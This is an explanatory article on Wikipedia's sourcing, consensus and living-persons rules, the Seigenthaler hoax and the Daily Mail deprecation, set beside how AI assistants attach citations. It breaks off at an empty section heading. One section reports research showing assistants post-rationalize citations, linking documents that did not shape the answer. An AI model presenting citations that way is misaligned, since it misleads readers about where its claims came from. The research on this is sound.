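# What Wikipedia's sourcing rules teach about contestable citations in AI assistants

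## How Wikipedia's sourcing rules and an assistant's citations work

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and correct. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started it in 2001, and anyone may edit most of its articles. In May 2021 it had more than 40 million registered users, of whom nearly 140,000 were active editors (Steinsson 2023, *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*). About a quarter of editors work mainly on the English edition. Most write under pseudonyms, so readers can seldom judge an article by who wrote it. They can instead check its citations, which tie statements to published sources.

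When AI assistants such as ChatGPT search the web, they now put links beside their sentences, which readers can follow much as they do on Wikipedia. If a citation is bad, a Wikipedia reader can remove the sentence or dispute its source in public, and later readers see the corrected version. Someone reading an assistant's answer usually has no way to change the answer that the next person receives.

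### The three content policies

Verifiability is one of three policies that govern what an English Wikipedia article may contain. As the policy stood in April 2024, readers must be able to check that every statement comes from a reliable source, meaning a published one with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. Quotations, and anything an editor has challenged or is likely to challenge, need an inline citation, which is a note attached to the statement itself. The source must support the statement explicitly, not only by inference. Reliability also depends on the claim, so a newspaper that is good enough for an election result is not enough for a medical claim. To judge reliability, editors look at the work, its author, the publication and the publisher, and they keep public ratings of publications that people repeatedly dispute.

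Wikipedia's ban on original research stops editors from adding facts or conclusions that no reliable source has published. If one source states A and another states B, an editor may not combine them to imply C. The policy's example is a sentence that pairs the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace with the 160 wars since its founding. Each half may have a good source, but together they imply that the UN has failed. Adding "only" before "160 wars" makes the same facts imply that it has succeeded. The policy doesn't require a citation for "the capital of France is Paris," because nobody doubts that a source exists.

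The third policy, neutral point of view, requires editors to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources, without taking sides. According to Steinsson, most disputes on the site center on this policy. *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026), from Citizens and Technology Lab, describes a 2023 dispute over whether to call Petro Poroshenko, a former president of Ukraine, an "oligarch". An editor named Valentyn proposed citing the competing accounts side by side, including those of the media, scholars, Poroshenko himself, and Ukrainians responding to opinion polls. The other editors agreed, and the article has kept that structure since.

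For years Wikipedia's verifiability policy set the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth", meaning that editors may not add a fact, even one they are certain of, until a reliable source has published it. Some readers thought this meant Wikipedia did not care about truth, and editors responded with "Verifiable but not false", an explanatory essay with no binding force. By 2024 the old wording survived only in a footnote to the policy, but the principle has not changed much. A published source is required but does not guarantee inclusion. Editors can agree to leave out verifiable material, and exceptional claims need several high-quality sources.

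The rule suits a project of strangers because two people who disagree about a date can check the same page of the same book, whereas comparing how sure they are would not settle the matter. However, an error in a reputable newspaper also meets the standard, at least until someone finds a better source that contradicts it.

### One disputed sentence

Suppose an editor named Ana adds "The river bridge opened in 1931" to an article about a town and cites a page in a local history. Nobody has to approve the edit. Wikipedia's editors make decisions by consensus, which they reach through public discussion and judge by the weight of the arguments, not by counting votes. Under the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's consensus policy, most consensus is silent, so an edit has consensus until someone objects.

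Ben, another editor, looks up the page, finds that 1931 is the year construction began, and removes the sentence. The burden of proof lies with whoever adds or restores material. If Ana had given no source, Ben could have removed her sentence for that reason alone, and nobody could properly have restored it without one. According to Wikipedia's page on verifiability challenges, even an editor who is sure the remover is wrong needs a source to restore the material, though vandalism and other bad-faith removals do not count as challenges.

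Because Ana cited a source, Ben has a duty too. Once an editor has cited something in good faith, anyone who removes the text must name a specific problem, such as an unreliable source or one that does not support the claim. Ben can name such a problem, but he could also have left the sentence in place and added a "failed verification" tag to warn readers. The equivalent tag for a statement with no source is "citation needed".

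This division of labour makes it easy to challenge a sentence and leaves most of the work to the person who wants to keep it. An editor could abuse this by deleting whole paragraphs of unsourced text. The policy's notes discourage large-scale deletion without other efforts to improve the material, and also discourage removing only material that favours one point of view.

Ana restores the sentence, this time citing a bridge enthusiast's personal website that gives 1931 as the opening year. Ben accepts that the website supports the claim but objects that it is unreliable because its owner published it without anyone checking it. They take the dispute to the article's talk page, the public discussion page that every article has. In Steinsson's account of a typical dispute, the article returns to its earlier state while editors look for agreement on the talk page. They are supposed to base their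 arguments on policy and sources, and "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight.

If Ana and Ben can't agree about the bridge, they can ask people outside the dispute. Because only two editors are involved, they can request a third opinion, which is not binding. They can also post on the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, a public page where anyone can ask whether a source is good enough for a particular statement. For larger disputes, they can open a request for comment, a formal, advertised discussion that an uninvolved editor usually closes with a written summary.

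Several rules protect these discussions from manipulation. Editors must word their notices neutrally. They may not invite only people who share their view, use a second account to pose as another participant, or take the same question from board to board until they get the answer they want. When a discussion about adding something ends without agreement, the earlier version normally stands, so the town's article would still omit the date. Administrators can block an editor who keeps reverting others' changes, and the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel, can impose penalties for misconduct, but neither decides questions of content, such as when the bridge opened.

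If Ana later finds a 1931 newspaper report of the opening ceremony, she can use it to reopen the decision, but reopening a recent decision with nothing new to offer counts as disruption. According to a description of the system by IEEE, the engineers' professional association, the wiki software logs each change with its time and contributor, and anyone can restore an earlier version. Years later, a reader can still find out who added the date, who removed it, and what reasons they gave.

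### One question to an assistant

Someone asks an AI assistant when the river bridge opened. If the assistant is retrieval-augmented, it searches for documents and writes its answer partly from what it finds. It does this using a language model, a program that produces text by predicting likely sequences of words from patterns in its training text.

The model or the software around it first decides whether to search. Without a search, the date comes from the model's training and isn't drawn from any particular document. The art historian Wunsch, in *Sources and Verifiability in the Age of AI*, tells students that verifiability means anyone should be able to reverse engineer a Wikipedia article from its sources. Readers can't do this with an answer from a language model that hasn't searched, however often the model is right.

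If the system does search, it turns the question into one or more queries, perhaps the town's name with "bridge" and "opening date". A search component then returns a ranked list of results. One common method converts the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks the passages by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

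Here q is the query's list and d is the passage's. The score measures how close the query and passage are in topic and wording, not whether the passage answers the question or answers it correctly. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) gives the example of two medical papers, one supporting a treatment and the other refuting it. A search of this kind will return them together because they mention the same things. Likewise, a passage about when work on the bridge began will rank close to one about when it opened.

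The software places the best passages in the model's input along with the question, and the model writes the answer. "Deep research" agents do this on a larger scale. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes them as agents that search for sources, read them and write a cited report.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways an assistant can add links to its answers. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) In the first, the model answers from training alone and the system then looks for supporting documents. In the second, the model sees retrieved documents while it writes, but a separate search then finds the links, which may point to documents the model never had. In the third, the model writes the citations into the answer as it goes. Only the third method can produce links that reflect how the model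 reached its answer, and it doesn't guarantee that they do.

An assistant's access to sources also limits what it can cite. Wunsch asked ChatGPT about Michelangelo's *Dying Slave* and got a competent overview with a bibliography of mostly real works. When asked to cite sources for particular statements, it linked to assorted websites instead of the major books in its own bibliography. When Wunsch asked why, the reply was that most of those books are not fully readable online. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, should not reject a reliable source because it is costly or hard to get. ChatGPT's explanation may be unreliable, since a model's account of its own behaviour is also generated text, but the pattern of links fits it.

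### Sources that cause a claim and sources that agree with it

A link beside a sentence suggests that the document supports the sentence and that the sentence came from the document, but either can be true without the other.

A source supports a claim if someone who reads it would agree that it states or implies the claim. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), which credits Rashkin and colleagues (2023) with formalizing the idea of source support, notes that an answer can be correct even when its citations don't support it. For example, if the bridge did open in 1931, an assistant that gives that year and links to the page about construction is correct, but its citation doesn't support the date.

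Wallat and colleagues call a citation "correct" when the document supports the statement, and "faithful" when the document was also among those retrieved and causally influenced the statement. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital can produce "Berlin" from training and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the document played no part in the answer. They call this post-rationalization. In a worse variety, the model cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* uses "faithfulness" for what Wallat and colleagues call correctness.

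A faithful citation and a post-rationalized one look identical to a reader. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes an experiment that can distinguish them. The researchers find a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles, and run the question again. For example, they might change 1931 to 1947 in every passage about a bridge. If the new answer gives 1947, the model used the passages; if it still gives 1931, the date came from training. The researchers discard cases where the new answer contains both dates or neither, and they exclude questions that already contain the value.

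It is a neat test, but I would not read too much into a single result. A model might use a passage that agrees with its training and override one that conflicts with it, so an answer that stays at 1931 does not quite prove that the original passage had no influence.

 The test also needs control over what the model receives, which an ordinary user of a commercial assistant does not have.

A claim is ungrounded if none of the retrieved documents supports it, so a claim can come from training without being ungrounded. For example, "Berlin" may come wholly from training even when a good retrieved document supports it.

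None of this matters under Wikipedia's rules. Ana may have heard the date from her grandmother and looked for a book afterwards, but if the book is reliable and states the date, she has met the burden of proof. By that standard, a post-rationalized citation is acceptable as long as the source supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues object that such citations foster misplaced trust, because readers assume the system relied on the document.

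What caused a claim also matters when people can dispute its citation. On Wikipedia, editors can remove a sentence that loses its only source. In an assistant, if the date came from training, removing the cited website doesn't remove the date from the model, and it can reappear in the next answer with another link or none. *From Fluent to Verifiable* points out that current research agents leave no trace from which a reader could reconstruct how the evidence led to a claim. They have nothing like the page history that shows what happened to Ana's sentence.

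### What makes a citation contestable

Attribution is the link that an answer makes between a claim and the source offered for it. Attribution is contestable when five conditions hold:

1. A person can see which source backs which claim.
2. That person can object that the source does not support the claim, or that it is unreliable.
3. Someone other than the answer's author gives a reasoned decision on the objection.
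4. The decision changes what later users see.
5. The record is open, and people can reopen the matter.

This definition is original to this reference but draws on contestable AI, which *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes as the study of AI systems that let users challenge their outputs. The paper takes three questions for sorting such systems from Leofante and colleagues (2024): what people contest, who contests it, and by what method. For citations, people contest the link between a claim and its source, any reader may object, and the method is a public objection that ends in a reasoned decision.

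Yin and colleagues consider a different kind of contest. One of their examples is a film recommender that scores a film from weighted arguments about its acting, themes and writing. Their algorithm adjusts the weights until the film reaches the score the user wants. That suits a matter of taste, but it would be a poor way to settle the bridge's date, because the person who objects to a date should not be able to choose it, and because the result has to hold for other readers too.

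*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) comes closer. Its principle of contestation calls for accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress, with remedies that repair the rules as well as the individual outcome. Abiri also recommends public statements of reasons and stable logs of changes, but warns about private companies that build their own courts. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but in Abiri's view it cannot justify one company holding that power.

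A company that met all five conditions but chose the reviewers and wrote the rules itself would face the same difficulty. Wikipedia's editors write most of their own rules, but the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, has legal control over it, and its decisions override editors' consensus.

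## The Seigenthaler biography and the rules on living people

A wrong opening date for a bridge does little damage while Ana and Ben argue about it, but a false accusation against a living person does damage every day it stays up. A case in 2005 led Wikipedia's editors to write stricter rules for such claims.

### A false biography

On 26 May 2005, someone without an account created a short Wikipedia article about John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor who had worked for Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s and later carried his coffin. The article stated that Seigenthaler "was thought to have been directly involved in the Kennedy assassinations", meaning those of both John and Robert, and added, "Nothing was ever proven." It also claimed that he had lived in the Soviet Union from 1971 to 1984. Seigenthaler (2005) wrote in *A false Wikipedia 'biography'* that only the sentence about his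 job with Kennedy was true.

Three days later a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" and changed nothing else. Nobody edited the page again for almost four months. *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, The Signpost, reports that very few other articles linked to the page. Editors therefore had little reason to come across it.

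In September a friend told Seigenthaler, then 78, about the article. On the 23rd, when the text had been up for 120 days, a colleague replaced it with Seigenthaler's official biography and left the note "The previous entry was bogus." That biography was under copyright, so another editor rewrote it the next day. The accusation stayed in the page history, where anyone could read it, until Seigenthaler contacted Jimmy Wales and an administrator deleted the old versions. Seigenthaler dated the deletion to 5 October, so the article he wrote about the episode gives the total as 132 days. The Signpost dated it to 7 October.

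By then the text had spread to Answers.com and Reference.com, which copied Wikipedia automatically without checking it. Seigenthaler's son, a journalist at NBC News, found it on both sites, where it stayed for three weeks after Wikipedia had deleted it. Wikipedia's rules do not apply to copies, whether on sites like these or in the training text of a chatbot that later describes someone wrongly.

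Seigenthaler also tried to find the author. He traced the editor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to a customer of the internet provider BellSouth. BellSouth would not name the customer without a subpoena, which required filing a lawsuit, and he chose not to file one. He could not sue Wikipedia because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects websites from libel suits over what their users post.

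Seigenthaler's article appeared in *USA Today* on 29 November 2005. He wanted to identify the biography's author and to warn people that Wikipedia was "a flawed and irresponsible research tool", and he blamed Congress for shielding people who post such material. He also called on Wikipedia to make contributors sign their names, according to Macmillan's *MEDIA LITERACY Case Study*, a textbook exercise about the affair. Wikipedia has never required this.

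In December, Brian Chase, a manager at a Nashville delivery firm, came forward as the author and gave Seigenthaler a letter of apology. Page reported in *Author apologizes for fake Wikipedia biography* that Chase had meant the text as a joke on a co-worker and had thought Wikipedia was "some sort of 'gag' encyclopedia".

### What Wikipedia changed

Wales announced in early December 2005 that people without accounts could no longer create articles, though they could still edit existing ones. The restriction was easy to get around, since opening an account doesn't require a real name. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016), a study of more than 20,000 hoax articles, found that hoaxes tend to come from accounts registered for the purpose.

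English Wikipedia later tightened this rule so that only "autoconfirmed" accounts, normally at least four days old with ten edits, can publish a new article directly. The Signpost (2026) reports that 74 people discussed in August 2026 whether to change the thresholds for this status and for a more trusted one. They agreed only to measure an account's age from its first edit instead of its registration.

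The larger change was a policy on biographies of living persons, which editors created on 17 December 2005. While drafting it, they considered "do no harm" as a rule of thumb, according to Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm. The May 2024 version has a weaker rule that editors must always consider the possibility of harm to the subject.

Suppose Ana now adds to the town's article that the mayor took a bribe over repairs to the bridge, and cites a local blog. Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy applies even though the article is about a town, because it covers living people wherever they appear on the site, including talk pages and the short notes editors attach to their changes. It can also cover someone who died within the past two years or so.

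Ben first asks whether the claim is contentious and whether its source is poor. An accusation of bribery is contentious. The blog is a poor source because editors may never use a self-published source about a living person unless that person wrote it. They also may not rest such a claim on tabloid journalism alone, on court records, or on conclusions they draw by combining several sources.

Ben must then remove the sentence at once, without waiting for discussion. He could have left the sentence about the bridge's date up and tagged it. In a 2006 message titled "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information", Wales told editors to remove a suspicious statement that would be libellous if false and ask about it on the talk page, rather than tag it "citation needed". The same rule covers contentious praise, so Ben could also remove an unsourced claim that the mayor had saved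 a drowning child.

If Ana puts the sentence back, Ben may take it out again. Normally an editor who undoes other people's work on a page more than three times in a day risks a block, but removals under this policy are exempt. Editors disagree about what the exemption covers, and the policy advises going to a noticeboard instead of relying on it. Administrators may lock the page or block Ana even if they have been editing the article themselves.

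Ana needs consensus before she can restore the sentence unchanged. In an ordinary dispute, a sentence that has stood for years would usually stay if editors deadlocked, but here a deadlock keeps it out. She could instead offer better sources. Even then, if the accused were a private citizen and not a mayor, editors would have to seriously consider leaving the accusation out until there was a conviction.

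Administrators may also delete a whole article at once if it is unsourced and negative and has no acceptable earlier version. If a biography of a living person has no source for any statement, anyone may propose deleting it, and it may be deleted after seven days unless someone adds a source.

Seigenthaler got his page cleaned up by telephoning Wikipedia's founder. The policy gives other people more ordinary routes:

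- They can correct an obvious error themselves. Wikipedia discourages people from writing about themselves, but editors should not treat a subject's removal of badly sourced material as vandalism.
- They can explain the problem on the article's talk page, or ask uninvolved editors for help on a noticeboard for biographies of living people.
- If the page contains private information or possible libel, they can ask the "oversight" team to remove it from the page history as well.
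- They can e-mail a volunteer response team about legal or other serious concerns, and if none of this works they can contact the Wikimedia Foundation.

In December 2025, Wikipedia's *Biographies of living persons/Noticeboard* still directed people to the talk page first, according to a copy of the page. Anyone who reports a defamatory passage must link to the edit that added it instead of pasting the words, so that the complaint does not spread the accusation.

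### How fast editors remove errors

Wales had said in a television interview that volunteers correct mistakes within minutes, and Seigenthaler cited his own case to refute this. Several researchers have planted errors in Wikipedia to measure how quickly volunteers correct them.

Alexander Halavais, a professor, inserted small falsehoods into Wikipedia, such as that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years. He expected the obscure ones to last, but volunteers removed them all within three hours, as Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) reported. An editor who catches one false statement can look up the same person's other changes, though, so one catch may have exposed the rest.

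The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to avoid this problem when he planted "fibs" in the biographies of famous and semi-famous philosophers. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a publishing blog, reported that editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, with a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes. They took about twice as long on the less prominent articles. The median can cover only the corrected fibs, since at least half were still uncorrected after two days. Magnus later repeated the test and reported "surprisingly similar results" in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023).

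Newer figures need the same caution. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) reports that other editors took a median of 105 minutes to undo newcomers' edits, but the median covers only edits undone within 48 hours. It excludes errors that lasted three days or are still there.

Kumar and colleagues measured how long hoaxes lasted on Wikipedia, using 21,218 articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Since November 2007, volunteers have checked new articles as they arrive, reaching 80% of them within an hour. Counting from that check, editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour, 92% within a day, 94% within a week, and 96% within a month. About one hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year.

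If S(t) is the share of hoaxes still standing after t days, then the chance that a hoax which has lasted t days will last another d days is

$$P(\text{another } d \text{ days} \mid t \text{ days so far}) = \frac{S(t+d)}{S(t)}$$

After one day 8% of hoaxes remain, and after a month about 4%, so a hoax that survives its first day has about a 50% chance of lasting another month. It has an 18% chance of lasting another year, while a new hoax has a 1% chance of lasting a year. If editors caught 92% of the remaining hoaxes every day, fewer than one in a hundred would outlast the second day. But the organised check happens only once, and after that a hoax stays until somebody happens to doubt it. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a dataset of hoax articles, describes the same pattern in their edit histories, with many edits at the beginning and end and very few in between.

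These figures probably make Wikipedia look more reliable than it is, because they include only the hoaxes that somebody caught. They also leave out false sentences in articles about real people and things, because Wikipedia has no tag that would let researchers find them. Kumar and colleagues put the Seigenthaler text in this category.

Some hoaxes last because almost nobody reads them. Mustelodon, an invented extinct mammal, had an article for 14 years and 9 months, which The Signpost (2020) called the longest documented run at the time. An article on Jacob Isaacson, an American composer whom a musician invented for a one-off performance, lasted from June 2008 until February 2026. It drew less than one view a day, and no other article linked to it.

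But a hoax can survive even when many people read it. In 2013 a student created an article about Alan MacMasters, supposedly the Scottish inventor of the electric toaster. Newspapers, museums and government bodies repeated the story, and the hoaxers then cited some of those reports in the article. The hoax lasted until 2022, when a teenager noticed that the photograph was doctored. Kumar and colleagues found that heavily viewed hoaxes are detected only slightly sooner than others. They also asked people to pick the hoax from pairs of one hoax and one genuine article, without looking anything up. People chose correctly only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because they tended to trust well-formatted articles.

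A Wikipedia article can keep citing a source for years after the source has been publicly discredited. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, looked at 1,181 citations to scientific papers that journals had retracted. About 72% needed repair, and those stayed up for a median of 3.68 years. The researchers counted a repair only if an editor removed the citation or warned readers in the main text; a notice in the reference list did not count. Editors repaired citations sooner when a bot had flagged the retraction, and later when other academics had cited the paper often. The journals had already judged these papers, so editors only had to connect each retraction with the article that cited the paper.

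### Who bears the cost of waiting

The living-persons policy governs what editors do once they look at a page, but it cannot make anyone look at a neglected one. The volunteer who corrected the spelling of "early" in May 2005 had the accusation on the screen, and would have had to delete it under the later policy.

The reason for deleting first is a comparison of costs. Say a claim has a probability p of being false. If it stays up during the argument and is false, its subject suffers some harm H each day. If it comes down and is true, readers lose something, L, each day. Removing it first is better when

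$$pH > (1-p)L$$

If a claim has a 10% chance of being false, removing it immediately is justified only when the harm it would do if false is more than nine times what readers would lose by waiting for it if true. A wrong date for a bridge hardly hurts anyone, so the sentence can stay up with a warning tag. A false bribery charge can force a mayor out of office, while readers lose little by learning of a real bribe a week late. Editors approximate this comparison by checking the source, which indicates how likely the claim is to be false, and whether the claim concerns a living person, which indicates how much harm it could do. The policy makes whoever wants to publish the claim wait, because the person it describes has more to lose.

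Living people also have a reason to check what is written about them. Seigenthaler's friends read his biography, and his complaint got the article's history deleted. Nobody could complain on behalf of Jacob Isaacson, an invented composer, and the delay in catching the hoax could not harm him.

One objection is that people with something to hide will use quick removal too. Politicians' offices were already interested in what Wikipedia published. In late 2005, according to Wikipedia's list of its own controversies, administrators blocked the IP address of the US House of Representatives from editing. Under the living-persons policy, a mayor who did take a bribe can have the accusation deleted within minutes if its only source is a blog.

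Under Wikipedia's policy on living people, an allegation that is noteworthy, relevant and well documented belongs in the article even if the subject dislikes it. In the policy's example, a politician denies an affair that several major newspapers have reported. The article should report the affair as an allegation and include the denial. The policy also considers it a form of bias to remove proper material simply because the subject objects.

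Wikipedia's rules on living people protect true accusations that the press has covered well. They do much less for true accusations that only one reliable publication has covered, or none, because editors should leave out an allegation against a public figure if they cannot find several independent sources. This most benefits people like the mayor of a small town with no local newspaper. It harms the people the mayor wronged, whose accusations may be delayed or never appear.

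The reply also depends on someone noticing an improper removal. If the mayor's office deletes a well-sourced sentence from a page that nobody watches, the deletion can go unnoticed for as long as a false sentence would, and readers are even less likely to spot it. The studies of planted errors and hoaxes count false material that editors were slow to remove, but not true material that someone removed and nobody restored.

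## The Daily Mail decision and Wikipedia's public ratings of sources

Ben's objection to the bridge enthusiast's website covered one source for one sentence. Editors who distrust a national newspaper have to repeat their argument in every article that cites it, often with people who missed the earlier discussions. In 2017, English Wikipedia's editors tried to settle the question once for the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid that had one of the most widely read news websites in the world. Their decision became the model for later rulings on dozens of other sources.

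### The request for comment

Editors had discussed the Mail's reliability since at least early 2015, according to a Wikimedia Foundation statement reproduced in *The Daily Mail does not run Wikipedia* (TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth, 2017). In January 2017 a pseudonymous editor, Hillbillyholiday, opened a request for comment on the Reliable Sources Noticeboard and proposed prohibiting the paper as a source. The proposal, quoted in *Wikipedia ban condemned by Daily Mail* (Mayhew, 2017), asked for "something just short of blacklisting". Editors could still cite the Mail if they showed a need to use it over other sources.

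Supporters of the decision accused the Daily Mail of inventing things. The Outline's *Wikipedia's method for sorting out "good" and "bad" sources is a mess* recounts that the Mail once published a made-up report, including quotations, of the wrong verdict in the Italian trial of Amanda Knox, an American whom Italy's highest court later cleared of murder. In a comment that appears in The Wikipedian's *What's the Truth, What's the Use?*, one supporter argued against citing the Mail even for sports scores, because other papers would carry any real result and "if the Daily Mail is the only source, it probably didn't happen."

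That argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. Let p be the share of the Mail's stories that are false, s the chance that other outlets repeat a false one, and r the chance that they also report a true one. Then

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{only the Mail has it}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the Mail's stories are false and other outlets repeat a fifth of those. On a subject where other outlets report 95% of the true stories, a story that only the Mail carries has a 46% chance of being false. Where they report only half, the chance is about 8%. The supporter's argument is therefore strong for football results and weaker for scoops. According to The Wikipedian, the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, was for a time the only outlet reporting an affair by the presidential candidate John Edwards. Wikipedia's editors argued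 about whether to mention it until other outlets confirmed the story.

One opponent of the proposal saw no reason for a blanket ban on a mass-circulation newspaper, and thought the real problem was editors who did not know which sources suited which claims. Others said that the Mail was reliable on some subjects. The editors who closed the discussion answered that, if so, better sources should exist for those subjects too, according to BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source*. But The Outline's reporter met an editor who had cited the Mail within the past week because nobody else had written about the subject. Opponents also argued that the paper may have been more reliable in the past, and the closing editors allowed for that possibility in their summary.

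One administrator closed the discussion and four others co-signed, which is more than usual. Mayhew wrote that the motion passed within 24 hours, but the debate had run for about a month. Reports also differ on how many editors took part and how many were in favour, though the count should not have decided the matter. The Outline counted 77 participants, two-thirds of them in favour, while Mayhew gave 58 supporters out of 84. The Mail later counted 53 supporters plus five administrators, which may be where Mayhew's 58 comes from.

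The closers found the Mail "generally unreliable" and said its use as a reference was "to be generally prohibited, especially when other more reliable sources exist". The ruling also covered the paper's website. Editors were not to treat coverage in the Mail as evidence of notability, Wikipedia's test of whether a subject deserves an article. The closers asked volunteers to review the thousands of existing citations and called for a filter to warn anyone who tried to add a new one.

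### What deprecation does

Newspapers around the world reported the decision as a ban. AFP's headline was *Wikipedia editors ban 'unreliable' Daily Mail as source* (2017). Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, thought "ban" was a strange word for a site that anyone can edit. It described an agreement among the most active editors to stop linking to the Mail and to fix articles that did.

Editors now call such a source "deprecated", meaning that they have generally prohibited its use after a request for comment. The Mail was the first source they deprecated. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, as of May 2024, the main purpose of deprecation is to save time by ending repeated discussions of the same source. Deprecation is supposed to record a status the source already had under the ordinary rules. An editor cannot defeat a proposal to deprecate a source by pointing to another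 that is just as bad, since that argument would protect every bad source.

Suppose Ana cites a deprecated tabloid for the reopening of the town's bridge. If she has no account, or one less than seven days old, a program called XLinkBot will typically undo her edit. If her account is older, she sees a message about the consensus against the source. She can dismiss it and save the page, but the software tags her edit so that Ben and others can find it. Blacklisting, a separate measure used mostly for spam, would stop her from saving the link at all.

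These measures came after the decision. In 2017 The Outline found that nobody had switched on the warning for the Mail, so a newcomer could learn of the decision only by having an edit undone. According to Wikipedia's page, the first automatic measure against the Mail came in 2018.

Editors can still cite the Mail for its own views in an article about the paper, and elsewhere if they can show that it is uniquely reliable for the point. The same reasoning applies to other deprecated sources. For example, Wikipedia's perennial sources list, a public summary of such rulings, allows editors to cite Occupy Democrats, an American left-wing site, for its opinions but not for facts.

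About 10,000 links to the Mail were in use in 2017. An editor who found one was supposed to look for a better source. If there was none, the editor had to decide whether to believe the Mail, and then keep the link or delete the claim. Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources says editors should review each case separately, but they have disagreed over how quickly to remove such citations. In November 2019, one editor complained on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard that people used the word "deprecated" without agreeing on what it meant. Two years later, editors on the same noticeboard argued about an edit that had removed a deprecated source because generally reliable ones covered the claim. One editor called the removal "obscene" and said deprecated did not mean "to be removed on sight".

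In early 2026 English Wikipedia deprecated Archive.today, a site that publishes no journalism but stores copies of web pages, which lets readers check a citation after the original has disappeared. The Signpost reported that the decision came after the site attacked a blog with a flood of traffic and altered saved content. Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to it. An archive that alters its copies does wider damage than a newspaper that invents a story, because readers can no longer tell what the original pages contained for any publication it has stored, including good ones.

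### The newspaper's reply

The Mail called the decision a "politically motivated attempt to stifle the free press". In the statement that Mayhew printed, a spokesperson said the Mail had barred its journalists from relying on Wikipedia as a sole source since 2014, and complained that five anonymous administrators had endorsed the result after a secret exchange of e-mails. In March the paper added that the decision's 53 supporters were 0.00018% of Wikipedia's 30 million registered editors.

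That percentage is based on every account ever opened. About 135,000 people edited in a given month, according to The Outline, and 53 is about 0.04% of them. That is still a tiny share, and some editors agreed that organisers should have advertised the debate better. However, anyone could join the discussion and see the evidence. If the closers did confer privately, readers could still compare their published reasons with the arguments on the page. Editors challenged the ruling in another request for comment, which upheld it in 2019.

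The Mail's best evidence was its record with IPSO, a British press regulator. The Mail and its website had together published more than half a million stories in the previous year, and IPSO had upheld only two complaints of inaccuracy against each. Mayhew's publication, Press Gazette, found four upheld rulings against each over the regulator's first two years. But these counts include only complaints that someone pursued to a ruling, so they leave out any invented quotation that nobody complained about and any complaint that ended in a settlement.

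*The Times* suspected that editors disliked the Mail's opinions more than its inaccuracy. Hillbillyholiday made that suspicion harder to answer by joking in a public message, after the decision, about having used the Mail's own tactics of sensationalism and misrepresenting sources to win. The joke does not show that the examples were false, and other participants could check them. But whoever frames the question in such a debate has some influence over the answer, so it is fair to ask about their motive.

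Taking part also had personal consequences. TeeVeeed and colleagues report that, according to the editor Hillbillyholiday, people from the Mail twice visited a member of the editor's family uninvited. Jimmy Wales publicly offered to help. Pseudonyms make it hard to know who decided a case, which was one of the Mail's complaints, but they also protect people who challenge a publisher with far more money and reach.

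### The perennial sources list

In 2018 editors began to collect the results of such discussions in the perennial sources list. A source gets an entry because editors have argued about it repeatedly. The list is not a general catalogue of good and bad sources, according to its introduction. The list may omit both a respected journal that nobody has disputed and an obvious spoof.

| Rating | What it means for an editor | Examples |
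|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normally acceptable within its field | *The New York Times*, CNN |
| No consensus, or additional considerations | Depends on the claim and the article | *National Review*, *China Daily* |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid; never use for claims about living people | Daily Kos, The Daily Wire |
| Deprecated | Generally prohibited, usually with an automatic warning | *Daily Mail*, Occupy Democrats |
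| Blacklisted | The software refuses links | Natural News, The Points Guy |

Sources get the middle rating for different reasons. Editors disagree about some, and others are good for one purpose but poor for another. According to a companion page to the list, editors grouped them together because they all need a closer look before anyone cites them.

Most disputes about sources never reach the list. A few people reply to a question on the noticeboard, and the thread goes into an archive, which had more than 480 pages by June 2025. The noticeboard's instructions describe the replies as generally dependable but not as policy. Editors should not start a request for comment to classify a source unless articles cite it widely and people have discussed it repeatedly. In these requests, participants usually choose among standard options that run from "generally reliable" to deprecation.

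The list has no authority of its own. Under a 2022 version, editors in doubt were to defer to the linked discussions instead of the coloured icons. Anyone who wants to reopen a rating can use those discussions to see what editors considered. In 2019, for example, editors deprecated a batch of websites that they associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, including that of the television channel 112 Ukraine. A year later someone noticed from the record that nobody in that discussion had mentioned the channel. According to the list's entry, editors then held a new request for comment and settled on "generally unreliable", a milder rating.

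### One outlet, several ratings

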